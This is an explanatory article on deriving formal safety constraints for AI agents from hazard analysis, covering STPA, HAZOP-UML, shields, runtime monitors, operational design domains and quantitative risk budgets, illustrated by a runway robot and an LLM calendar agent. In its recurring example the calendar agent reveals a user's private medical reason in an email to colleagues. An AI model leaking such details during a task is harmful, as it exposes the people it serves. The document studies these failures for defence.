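# From hazard analysis to formal limits on what an AI agent may do

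## Hazards, states, actions and constraints

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses an action, and observes the result before choosing again. Its surroundings may be physical, as they are for a robot or a car, or they may be files, calendars and mailboxes that a program built on a large language model (LLM) reaches through software tools. Either kind of agent can do harm during an ordinary task. Safety engineers, who faced the same problem in aircraft and chemical plants, first list the ways a system could cause harm and then derive from that list what the system must never do. For an AI agent, the second step produces a constraint model, a formal description of the situations the agent may enter and the actions it may take in each, which is kept separate from the agent's goal.

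Limiting an agent to permitted actions is attractive because engineers can check a description of those actions, whereas nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will always choose well. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) review this technique for agents that learn by trial and error, and stress that every guarantee depends on a model of the world. If the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the agent can cause harm even if every action passes the check.

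### A runway robot and a calendar agent

*Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) studies a prototype robot from the French company Sterela that drives along airport runways at night to measure the brightness of the lamps. Its light sensor sticks out to one side and passes 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps at up to 1.4 metres per second. The operator supervises with a tablet from the end of the runway and cannot see the robot directly.

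The software case comes from *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026). Its design example is a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts using tools for listing events, changing an event and sending email. In the opening scenario, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting but reveals the reason in its email to colleagues, even though no attacker is involved.

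### Losses, hazards and risk

A loss is an outcome the stakeholders will not accept. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a widely used method of hazard analysis, lists injuries, damaged vehicles, pollution, a failed mission and leaked information as losses. A hazard is a system state or condition that leads to a loss when the environment is unfavourable. In the handbook's example, a nuclear power plant's release of radioactive material is the hazard because the plant's engineers control it. Whether the release kills anyone depends on the wind and on where people live, which the engineers do not control.

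A hazard can therefore occur without any loss, for instance when a chemical plant leaks while the wind is blowing out to sea. In this vocabulary, brake failure is a possible cause of a hazard, such as a vehicle coming too close to an obstacle, but is not itself a hazard, although everyday English would allow the word. The vehicle's closeness to the obstacle would be just as serious a hazard if a software error had caused it. Leveson and Thomas reserve "hazard" for states that the designers want the system never to enter. Being in flight is therefore not a hazard for an aircraft, even though it could crash, because flying is what the aircraft is for.

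For the robot, being inside a prohibited zone is a hazard whether or not an aircraft is nearby. For the calendar agent, the hazard is a message with private details being sent to someone who has no right to them.

Risk is the severity of a loss combined with its likelihood. People use it before writing a constraint model, to decide which hazards deserve a constraint and how strict that constraint should be. A simple constraint model has no term for risk itself.

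An analyst can easily turn a hazard into a first constraint by inverting it, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". Leveson and Thomas add a second form, which specifies what must happen if prevention fails. If two aircraft do come too close, something must detect it and keep them from colliding. Neither form prescribes a device, because choosing one too early can lead analysts to overlook a better one.

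### States, actions and the constraint model

To make such a sentence precise enough for a machine, engineers need a model of what the agent can do. A state is one situation, described at the model's level of detail. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and a transition is the step to the next state. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone on a city grid, where each cell is a state and the actions are north, east, south and west. Wind from the southwest makes the transitions uncertain. A drone that heads north from cell 4A reaches 4B with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ the wind carries it diagonally into 5B, where a building stands. A model with states, actions and a probability for each possible next state is called a Markov decision process.

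The designer decides how much to include in a state. The drone model can leave out the temperature and even the destination, since neither affects whether the drone hits a wall. The calendar agent's state must record which event details the agent has read and which attendees have not yet been told about a change, because rules about private details and missing notifications depend on this information.

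Now write $S$ for the set of all states (the state space) and $A$ for the set of all actions (the action space). The constraint model consists of:

- a set $P \subseteq S$ of permitted states, and
- a function $K: S \to 2^A$ that gives, for each state, the set of actions permitted there ($2^A$ means all the subsets of $A$).

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a function of the same form and adds the rule that the agent's chosen action goes ahead unchanged whenever it is in the permitted set.

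In every state in $P$, $K$ must allow at least one action, and every action it allows must lead to a state in $P$ whatever the modelled environment does. An agent that starts in $P$ then stays in $P$, so being in $P$ is an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the system reaches.

This requirement makes $P$ smaller than one might expect. In the worked example, a drone in 4A has not hit anything, but it can only go north or east from there, and a gust can turn either move into a collision at 5B. So $P$ must exclude 4A as well as the building. The remaining states form the safe set. From any of them, some choice of actions always keeps the agent out of hazardous states. $K$ still needs entries for states outside $P$, because an agent that ends up there (through a fault, say) needs to know which recovery actions are open to it.

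The calendar agent shows that $K$ can require actions as well as forbid them. Doshi and colleagues require the agent to email every attendee directly after each change to an event, and they forbid any email containing data private to anyone but its recipient. If the agent has just moved a meeting and has told everyone except Bob, $K$ rules out every option, including doing nothing, except an email to Bob that omits other people's private details.

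When no action is entirely free of risk, a constraint can limit the probability of reaching a bad state. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, requiring that the probability be no greater than a stated threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold and defend it.

A monitor applies the constraint model. It is independent of the agent, observes the state, and blocks, changes or replaces actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward and trial and error) usually call such a component a "shield". A monitor has incomplete information. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* describes a separate safety channel with only a partial view of the robot it protects, so the monitor acts on an estimate of the state.

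### Why a constraint is not a large penalty

A goal ranks outcomes, while a constraint removes some options before the ranking starts. A penalty for bad behaviour is part of the goal rather than a constraint, because an agent can offset the lost points by gaining enough elsewhere.

Suppose the calendar agent earns 1 point for an email that settles a conflict and loses 10 points if the email leaks something private. An agent that maximises its expected score will send the email whenever the chance of a leak is below 10 per cent. That threshold follows from two numbers that somebody picked for other reasons, and nobody decided that a 10 per cent chance of a leak was acceptable. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points lowers the threshold to 0.1 per cent, but may also produce an agent that sends hardly any email.

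*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that in some problems no penalty gives the right answer. In one example, the task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ the answer is $x = \pi/6$, where $\cos x$ is about 0.87. Suppose the limit is replaced by a penalty, so that the task is to minimise $\cos x + c \sin x$. For any $c$ below 1 the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1, twice the limit. For any $c$ above 1 it is at $x = 0$, which meets the limit but raises $\cos x$ to 1, higher than necessary. At $c = 1$ the two end points tie, so no value of $c$ gives the correct answer, which lies between them.

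For convex problems (roughly, those whose curves bend only one way), the right penalty coefficient exists, but designers rarely know it in advance. A stronger objection to penalties is that they weaken accountability. A constraint states a required level, so anyone can check whether the system meets it, and relaxing it is visible. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may still be the better choice for a soft preference.

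Their argument concerns training, and they grant that a constraint satisfied on training data may fail on new data. A shield instead blocks an action when the agent attempts it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with and without a shield in a grid world, where the agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into lava. Without a shield, the agent ended up with a reasonable score but kept slipping into lava throughout training. With a shield set to a risk threshold of 0.01 or 0.001, it earned high reward early and had only a few accidents, as one would expect with thresholds above zero. A grid world is much simpler than a runway, however.

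*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that shields, which block unsafe actions, provide hard safety in theory but often depend on a model of the system's dynamics, a predefined safe set or an outside supervisor. A penalty needs none of these, which partly explains its popularity. Even a constraint that reward cannot outweigh may be wrong, or so strict that the agent can no longer do its job.

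### Where the ideas came from

The oldest precursor of formal limits on an agent's actions is the interlock, a device that makes a dangerous combination of actions impossible. Nineteenth-century railways linked their signal levers so that a signalman could not clear two trains onto conflicting routes. A sensible constraint can still cause an accident if the system enforcing it misjudges the current state. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose software stopped pilots from engaging the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after touchdown, while it was in the air. On a very wet runway the wheels slid instead of spinning, so the software did not detect the landing and kept the reversers locked, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

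Systematic hazard studies developed in the process industries. In the 1960s, chemical engineers at the British company ICI began checking plant designs pipe by pipe, asking what would happen if there were more flow than intended, less, or none. This practice became the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), and Masson applied a method derived from it to the runway robot.

The mathematics of permitted actions owes much to supervisory control theory. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) traces the theory's history from 1980. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham) covers systems that change through abrupt events at irregular times, from computer operating systems to industrial processes. Given a model of the system and a specification, the theory yields a supervisor that disables certain events. The supervisor cannot prevent other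 events, such as a machine breaking down, so it has to act before they can do damage. Similarly, the drone in cell 4A cannot prevent wind and has to act before the wind can do damage.

Least privilege, a rule from computer security, gives a component only the access its task requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975. The rule limits what a program can do without requiring anyone to predict what it will do.

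Nancy Leveson treated safety as a matter of enforcing constraints on a system's behaviour, whereas engineers had mostly tried to stop parts from failing. In the Mars Polar Lander accident, no part had broken. The lander's legs produced false sensor signals when they unfolded, which was expected, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The calendar agent's leak also happened without a broken part. Doshi and colleagues note that the risk in such agents lies less in any single tool call than in how the calls combine.

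### From loss to review

The work proceeds from losses to hazards to constraints, then to the permitted region and its enforcement, and finally to review. A team that starts instead with a plausible rule, such as "no emails to outsiders", can miss a hazard. That rule would not have prevented the leak above, because the colleagues were insiders. Without a loss linked to the rule, the team also couldn't judge later how much the rule mattered or whether to relax it. For this reason, Leveson and Thomas link every constraint to its hazards and every hazard to its losses.

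Deriving a rule directly from a loss fails for a different reason. The agent's designers cannot enforce "No colleague may learn of a private illness", because colleagues may hear of it elsewhere. The hazard covers only what the agent writes. A requirement in plain English is still not enough, because an LLM will sometimes misinterpret it and no program can verify it. Doshi and colleagues first write that notification emails shall contain only essential details and nothing private without permission. They then restate this as a rule about data: non-attendees may not see event details, and no call to the email tool may carry data that the recipient may not see. A program can check this rule if the data are labeled.

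The permitted region must end before the prohibited zone begins. Because a robot needs distance to brake, a monitor that reacts only when the robot enters the prohibited zone reacts too late. Masson's monitor intervenes earlier, in warning states, with a margin based on the worst case for the robot's dynamics and the monitor's reaction time.

Unless something outside the agent enforces these constraints, they are only advice. Doshi and colleagues propose having an independent component intercept each tool call before it runs, but they tested the idea only in a formal model and left the working version for later. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies hazard analysis to an LLM-based tool that itself performs hazard analysis. It derives 21 principles for what the tool writes and eight for the machinery around it, and ties each to a specific point in the software's code. One hazard it found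 was a rulebook that changes between runs.

Review is necessary because no hazard list is certain to be complete and because systems change. For example, if the calendar agent gets a fourth tool that posts to a shared chat channel, it could disclose the same private detail there without breaking the rule about email.

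## Setting the scope and the tolerable risk

Before a team can list hazards, it has to decide whose losses count, where the system ends, what conditions to assume and how much risk to accept. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot later, because everyone who works on the hazards and constraints takes these decisions as given.

### Whose losses count, and where the system ends

A system can harm people who never use it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes a checklist that lists end users separately from the people whom a model or its data concern. If the calendar agent fails to notify Bob, an attendee, he misses the meeting even though he never chose to deal with an agent. The checklist also covers assets such as money, data and computing power.

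Khlaaf stresses that a system can do harm while doing exactly what its designers wanted. An automated car, for example, has to get into the right lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

Teams also differ in which events they count. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety process behind BMW's first "eyes-off" driving system, which lets the driver look away in motorway traffic jams. The paper excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) also counts incidents without injury, such as a car passing within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10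 km/h.

A team can miss a hazard completely because of where it draws the system boundary. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, engineers describe what a function should do and then look for deviations from that description. Werling and colleagues point out that if the description does not mention adapting speed to a bad road surface, nobody who follows the standard will assess potholes, since driving into one at full speed is not a malfunction. The calendar agent has a similar gap at its email tool. If the team draws the boundary at that tool, a recipient's mailbox that automatically forwards everything to an outside assistant is part of the environment, and the team has to write down what it assumes about such mailboxes.

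### The operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which designers intend a system to operate and for which they argue that it is safe. The term comes from automated driving. The standard definition, quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), covers restrictions on environment, place and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

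Werling and colleagues give a simplified example for a traffic-jam system. It drives on German motorways at up to 60 km/h, by day, at night and in tunnels, if all doors are closed and all seat belts fastened. In rain, ahead of a construction site or when the jam clears, the driver must take over. If the driver does not respond within a set time, the car comes to a controlled stop in its lane. This rule matters as much as the list of conditions, because conditions change during a journey and the car needs a safe fallback when it leaves its domain.

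*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on LLM agents, argues that operating outside the operational design domain (ODD) invalidates every guarantee that builds on it, however capable the system is. In its example, a robot could physically get through a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it from the corridor at certain hours. The ODD therefore includes policy limits as well as physical ones.

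A little probability shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance of a loss is at most $p$ for a task inside the domain, and a fraction $q$ of tasks falls outside it. The team has no safety argument for those tasks and has to assume the worst about them, so it can promise only

$$\Pr(\text{loss in a task}) \le p + q.$$

With $p$ at 1 in 10 million and $q$ at 1 in 1,000, the guarantee across all tasks is slightly worse than 1 in 1,000. Further work on behaviour inside the domain would barely improve it, so the team should instead make the system detect when it has left the domain and stop safely. The invariant in a constraint model has the same weakness, because it is guaranteed to hold only for environment behaviour that the model includes.

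Khlaaf wants to extend operational design domains (ODDs) from vehicles to AI systems in general. She argues that without an ODD, a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that assessing its risk is intractable. She therefore calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general. For the calendar agent, the domain might be one company's calendar, attendees from the company directory and three named tools.

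*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. They can still set limits on variables of the whole system, such as position, speed and weather. An office agent's inputs are mostly free text, which no sensor can measure the way a rain sensor measures rain, so a team can define the agent's domain much more firmly by tools, data and recipients than by what messages may contain.

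### How much risk is acceptable

A US military standard cited in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so calling a system safe involves judging what risk is acceptable. A common rule is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", but *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that somebody still has to determine that level.

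Werling and colleagues take their level from human drivers. For each grade of injury, they require

$$k \cdot \lambda_{\text{system}} < \lambda_{\text{human}},$$

where each $\lambda$ is a number of injuries per hour of driving and $k$, which is greater than 1, adds a margin. In their illustration, manual driving in comparable traffic causes 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours. The human rate for severe or fatal injuries is then $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, and the system has to do better by the factor $k$.

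The team then compares each hazard with this total and either accepts the risk, changes the product, or writes a safety requirement. Werling and colleagues accept the risk of a tree falling between the car and the vehicle in front, because they estimate that it would cause severe injuries at a rate of $6 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, about 0.4 per cent of the human rate. They advise dropping automatic lane changes when the feature would need a failure rate that seems unrealistic for the planned sensors. They write a safety requirement for the hazard of a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane.

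Changing the product, for example by narrowing the domain it operates in, usually reduces risk the most. But if the permitted accident rate is based on human drivers, and people have fewer accidents in the narrower domain, the permitted rate falls too, and the team has to assess the hazards again.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Most carmakers' hazard ratings contain no such rates. In the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) of ISO 26262, engineers list malfunctions, combine each with the driving situations in which it could do harm, and rate every combination on three scales. Severity (S) is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure (E) is how often or how long the vehicle is in that situation. Controllability (C) is how well the driver or others could prevent the accident, and C3 is the worst rating.

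The ratings combine into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the safeguards. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes this as a sum. The maximum, S3 + E4 + C3 = 10, gives ASIL D, the strictest level. A sum of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A sum below 7 requires only ordinary quality management.

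For the partly blocked lane, Werling and colleagues arrive at S3, E2 and C3, which add up to 8 and so give ASIL B. For each hazard with an ASIL, the engineers write a safety goal that inherits the level. Schönemann (2019), in *Derive Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, works through automated valet parking, where one goal is that the system shall prevent collisions between automated vehicles and persons. He breaks this goal down into requirements for sensing, planning and acting, such as determining a person's position and velocity within the minimum sensor range.

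Automation already makes the controllability scale less useful. Once a car is automated enough that the driver is allowed to look away, controllability is generally rated C3, the maximum, because the person in the car may be unable to intervene. Since nearly every hazard then gets the same rating, the scale does little to distinguish between them.

### A budget of permitted harm

Warg and colleagues, several of whom worked for companies developing automated driving, argue that the problem is more fundamental, because a HARA needs a complete list of relevant situations, and for an automated car their number is virtually infinite unless its domain is very small. They also object that a HARA treats the frequency of each situation as a fixed input. Engineers can measure how often human drivers meet a given situation, but an automated car sets its own speed and distance, which partly determines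 the situations it meets. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) likewise holds that exposure cannot be independent of the driving system.

Warg and colleagues give the example of a fault that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared on dry asphalt. This is a hazard with a human driver, who expects stronger brakes. An automated car that detects the fault can slow down and leave more room. If it is also designed to avoid braking above 3 metres per second squared for comfort, it will very rarely need to brake at 4. Engineers must therefore assume a driving style to rate the fault, but the rating is supposed to help them decide which driving style is safe. Warg and colleagues call this a risk of circular reasoning. They add that a single exposure figure ignores local conditions, such as winter snow or the number of pedestrians on a particular street.

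They propose a quantitative risk norm, which sets limits on outcomes. The first step is to divide outcomes into consequence classes, from frightened pedestrians and dented bodywork to deaths, and to give each class $j$ a maximum frequency $F_j$. The team then sorts all incidents into types by who is involved and at what speed. If $f_{jk}$ is the frequency with which incidents of type $k$ lead to consequences in class $j$, the norm requires for every class

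$$\sum_k f_{jk} < F_j.$$

Each incident type becomes one safety goal with a maximum frequency. One type in their example is a collision with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, at an impact speed below 10 km/h. They suppose that 70 per cent of these collisions cause light injuries and 30 per cent moderate ones. The frequencies below are invented to show how the budget works. If the team allows one such collision per million hours, $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour counts towards moderate injuries. If faster collisions contribute another $8 \times 10^{-7}$, the total of $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ exceeds a limit of $10^{-6}$ for moderate injuries. Halving the allowance for slow collisions brings the total down to $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$, but gives the engineers who build the pedestrian detection a harder goal to meet.

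Warg and colleagues claim that these safety goals can be complete by definition, because a well-built classification has a place for every conceivable incident. This is true only in the sense that every kind of collision has a limit. The classification doesn't identify what might cause a collision. They accept that engineers still need to analyse scenarios and failures when they design the car, so much of the difficulty has moved to a later stage. The benefit is that the target stays the same when the driving style changes.

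A budget also raises the question of who bears the harm. Automated vehicles might cause far fewer deaths than human drivers, but if children are harder to detect, everyone killed might be a child. Warg and colleagues say that hardly anyone would accept this, so limits on totals are not enough. They also expect people to object to a document that states how many deaths per hour are permitted. They answer that existing standards also contain such a tolerance, but only implicitly. *Risk Management Core* (2023) supports this, finding that ISO 26262 states neither the acceptance criteria behind its levels nor the amount of risk reduction required. The norm makes the tolerance explicit, but Warg and colleagues do not specify its value.

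### Rating software agents in Singapore

For office agents there are no accident statistics to start from. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (version 1.5, published 20 May 2026 and updated 5 June) lists factors for organisations to judge.

Impact depends on how much error is tolerable in the field of use, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or external systems, whether it can change data or only read them, and whether its actions can be undone. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the whole system, and reliance on an outside provider whose agent the organisation cannot inspect. Access to external systems also raises likelihood, because text from outside may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

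To illustrate reversibility, IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that sends emails to external parties. The calendar agent changes meetings and sends emails, so it makes more sense to rate each action than to give the whole agent a single rating, which would hide the difference in reversibility.

IMDA then advises organisations to "bound by design", preferably with deterministic limits. An instruction in the prompt not to use a tool is weaker than an access control that prevents the agent from calling it. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The pharmaceutical company MSD, for example, by default confines each agent inside another company's software to that platform, since the vendors may not have tested what happens across platforms. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft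 memos on where clients' wealth comes from, but they start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and staff make the decisions.

The most detailed case is Dayos, a company that replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos first scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the tickets into three tiers.

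| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the ticket with the user; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Accounting updates, failed connections between programs | Diagnose and propose a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

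The third question is useful because a person's approval is worth little if that person has no time to review the action. The first tier is more questionable. Dayos considers every action in it reversible, but if the agent grants an impostor a password reset, an engineer can reverse the reset but not the disclosure of anything the impostor has already read. Dayos also reports saving $121,000 a year on licences but gives no error rate for any tier, so the case shows how to sort tasks without establishing how well the sorting worked.

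IMDA tells organisations to decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is tolerable. It gives no numerical threshold. Dayos's three questions do not cover how many tickets the agent handles.

### From ten years to a single task

The number of tasks matters a great deal. As an illustration, suppose a company would tolerate one leak of private information by its calendar agent in ten years, on average, and the agent performs 1,000 tasks a day. The permitted probability of a leak per task is

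$$\frac{1}{1{,}000 \times 365 \times 10} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about 2.7 in 10 million. Now suppose that the team had instead written down a bound of 1 in 1,000 per task, which sounds strict. If tasks fail independently of each other, the chance of at least one leak on any given day is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

That is 63 per cent a day, with an average of one leak a day and about 3,650 in ten years.

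Even under the stricter bound, which allows an average of one leak in ten years, a company has a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak during the decade. A company that wants to be 95 per cent sure of having none in that time needs a bound of about 1.4 in 100 million per task. If the agent's maker sells it to 500 companies that each tolerate one leak in ten years, the maker should expect 50 leaks a year in total. That total may be unacceptable even if each customer accepts its own risk.

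The 63 per cent figures assume that leaks are independent, which is often untrue of software. For example, if an update makes the agent copy event descriptions into every email, it may leak hundreds of details in one afternoon after years without leaking any. Converting one leak in ten years to 2.7 in 10 million does not require independence, because it uses only an average.

### Where tiers and numbers mislead

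A requirement can be stricter than its tier suggests. The partly blocked lane received ASIL B, the second-lowest of four levels. Werling and colleagues also analyzed this hazard quantitatively, again with illustrative numbers. The car meets such a vehicle once every 50 hours. If it fails to react, it always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. To keep deaths from this cause below one in a billion hours, the system may fail in only 5 of every 10 million encounters. The highest level in IEC 61508, a general industrial standard that ties its levels to probabilities, covers failure rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per demand. The lane requirement is 20 times stricter than the lower end of that range.

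Tiers also don't show how risks add up. Under ISO 26262, a goal at ASIL A can pass its level on to thousands of software elements, and Warg and colleagues object that the label stays the same no matter how many of those elements could cause a failure. Verbal grades of likelihood can be just as imprecise. In one of Khlaaf's examples, "occasional" covers probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. If that were the probability per task, the calendar agent would cause between one and a hundred incidents a day.

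A calculated rate can also mislead, because it looks reliable even when its inputs are not. Werling and colleagues base their estimate for falling trees on one reported incident in ten years, which they double to be cautious. Data from human drivers may not describe the situations that automated cars face. Khlaaf doubts that anyone can yet quantify machine-learning failures the way engineers quantify failures of control equipment, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Demonstrating a bound of 2.7 in 10 million by testing alone would take millions of trials.

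Carmakers keep the tiers because, as Werling and colleagues note, there is no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically. Engineers instead rely on development methods that worked in past projects and use the tier to decide which of them to apply. But Werling and colleagues also find that even approximate numbers often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative ratings.

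For the calendar agent, a rough number is useful mainly because it rules out some fixes. If the LLM puts a private detail into one email in 1,000, it misses the target by a factor of more than 3,000, and rewording the prompt is unlikely to reduce the rate that much. The team would have to keep private details away from the LLM while it writes, or have a separate program check every email before it goes out.

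## Finding the hazards

Once a team has settled the system boundary, the operating conditions and the tolerable risk, it can look for hazards. Experts in a meeting will name many, but mostly ones they have met before. A hazard analysis method has them go through a model of the system piece by piece and ask the same questions about each piece. Two methods suit AI agents well, because a team can apply them before the agent exists and because they cover hazards that can occur even when nothing breaks. HAZOP-UML starts from the way people use the system, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from who or what controls it.

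### Guide words and a model of use

In a HAZOP study of a chemical plant, analysts pair each parameter of the process, such as flow, with short guide words, such as "more" or "reverse". A robot has no such obvious list of parameters. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, takes them from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for describing software and systems. The main example is a robotic walker that helps elderly patients stand up, walk and sit down. The analyst proceeds as follows:

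1. Describe each task as a use case, with the conditions that must hold before it, after it and throughout.
2. Draw a sequence diagram of the messages that pass between the people and the robot. A message can be a command, a gesture or a push on the handles.
3. Combine every condition and every message with each guide word, and write down any deviation that makes sense.
4. For each deviation, record the effect on the task, the effect in the real world, the worst-case severity, possible causes and a recommendation.
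5. Merge the real-world effects into a numbered list of hazards.

Before the robotic walker helps a patient stand up, its battery must hold enough charge to finish the task and to help the patient sit down again. Under the guide word "no", the robot starts lifting with too little charge and stops halfway. The patient may fall, so the analyst recommends working out the worst-case power consumption in advance. Under "other than", the robot has enough charge but registers too little, so it doesn't start, which confuses the patient but hurts nobody. The task has nine conditions and six guide words apply to each, so the analyst has 54 combinations to consider for this task before turning to the messages.

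Guide words also work on software. For example, the calendar agent sends attendees a message about a change. Applying "less" to the recipients gives an email that never reaches Bob. Applying "as well as" to the contents gives an email with the new time and the medical reason for the change, which is the leak that Doshi and colleagues describe.

Besides the hazards, the analyst lists assumptions for experts to confirm. The method leaves out ordinary machine hazards such as electric shock, which existing standards cover. Guiochet concedes that the diagrams do not record environmental conditions, although poor light, for example, may change a deviation's consequences.

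### What 1,623 deviations produced

Masson modelled the runway robot with five use cases, with 24 conditions, and five sequence diagrams, with 47 messages. Combining these with the guide words gave 1,623 deviations. Masson found a meaningful interpretation for 226 of them and a severity above zero for 97. These resulted in ten hazards, because many deviations lead to the same outcome.

In one deviation, the operator loads the wrong map and the robot plans a route through a prohibited zone. Masson recommends marking the zones on the ground, so the robot can detect them even with the wrong map, and monitoring the robot's distance from them. In another deviation, the robot drives to the wrong runway, which may be open for landing. No sensor on the robot could detect whether a runway is open, so the control tower has to validate the mission and the operator has to check where the robot is working.

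| Treatment | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Dangerous velocity; impossibility of freeing the runway; movement in an unauthorised zone; collision with an obstacle |
| Operating rule | Runway open to planes; insufficient battery charge; lamps not correctly checked; operator unavailable; robot falling during loading or unloading |
| Mechanical structure | Debris left on the runway |

A monitor could therefore address four of the ten. Five of the other six became operating rules, and the robot's mechanical structure has to prevent the last. A constraint model covers only the first row of the table, so the safety of the whole operation also depends on people following the rules.

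The analysis also changed the design. In an early plan, the robot would drive itself off the runway if an aircraft had to make an emergency landing. To rely on this, engineers would have had to certify the navigation, the sensors, the motors and the battery, whose charge the robot cannot measure precisely. Masson proposes instead that the robot report its position very reliably, so that the operator can fetch it.

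Only 6 per cent of the deviations had any severity, which illustrates the complaint in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) that HAZOP-UML is exhaustive but unfocused. Their method starts from the points at which the system has to make a decision, and combines every option with each possible state of the world and each state the system may have registered. For example, an office robot near a possible blind corner can continue, slow down, take another route or stop. The corner may or may not exist, and the robot may or may not have registered one, so there are 16 combinations.

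Osborne and colleagues' method considers the environment, which HAZOP-UML leaves out, and also exposes hazards in actions that look cautious. A driverless shuttle can endanger a cyclist by entering a roundabout in front of them, but it can also cause a rear-end collision by braking sharply at an empty one. Osborne and colleagues still use HAZOP to examine the dangerous combinations in detail, so their method mainly helps them choose where to focus that work. It depends on having found all the decision points, and they acknowledge that checking this needs further work.

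### From losses to unsafe control actions

STPA is the method that Leveson and Thomas's handbook teaches. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four stages:

1. Identify the losses, the hazards that can lead to them and the system boundary.
2. Draw the control structure. It contains the controllers (people, teams or programs), the control actions they can take and the feedback they receive.
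3. For every control action, ask in which contexts it would lead to a hazard. An action that does so is an unsafe control action.
4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about, or how a correct command could fail to take effect.

In the calendar agent's control structure, the user instructs the agent, which acts on the calendar and the mail system. The tools return event details and error messages as feedback. One of the agent's control actions is sending a notification, and in the third stage the analyst asks four questions about it.

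| How the action goes wrong | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent does not email Bob after moving a meeting that he is due to attend |
| Given | The agent sends an email with details that its recipient may not see |
| Wrong time or order | The agent emails the attendees before the calendar has accepted the change, and the change then fails |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply to a single email, but does apply to access: the agent keeps its access to a mailbox after the task is over |

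In the fourth stage, analysts work out why the agent might take each unsafe action. The agent might leak the medical detail because the calendar tool returns the full text of an event without marking the private parts. It might leave out Bob because the tool returns an old list of attendees. In both cases the agent acts on a wrong process model, which is STPA's term for a controller's internal picture of what it controls. Analysts new to AI may not know which causes to look for, so *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts for each part of the control loop. The prompts cover a single, simple loop in operation and do not yet fully address systems with several agents or systems that modify themselves.

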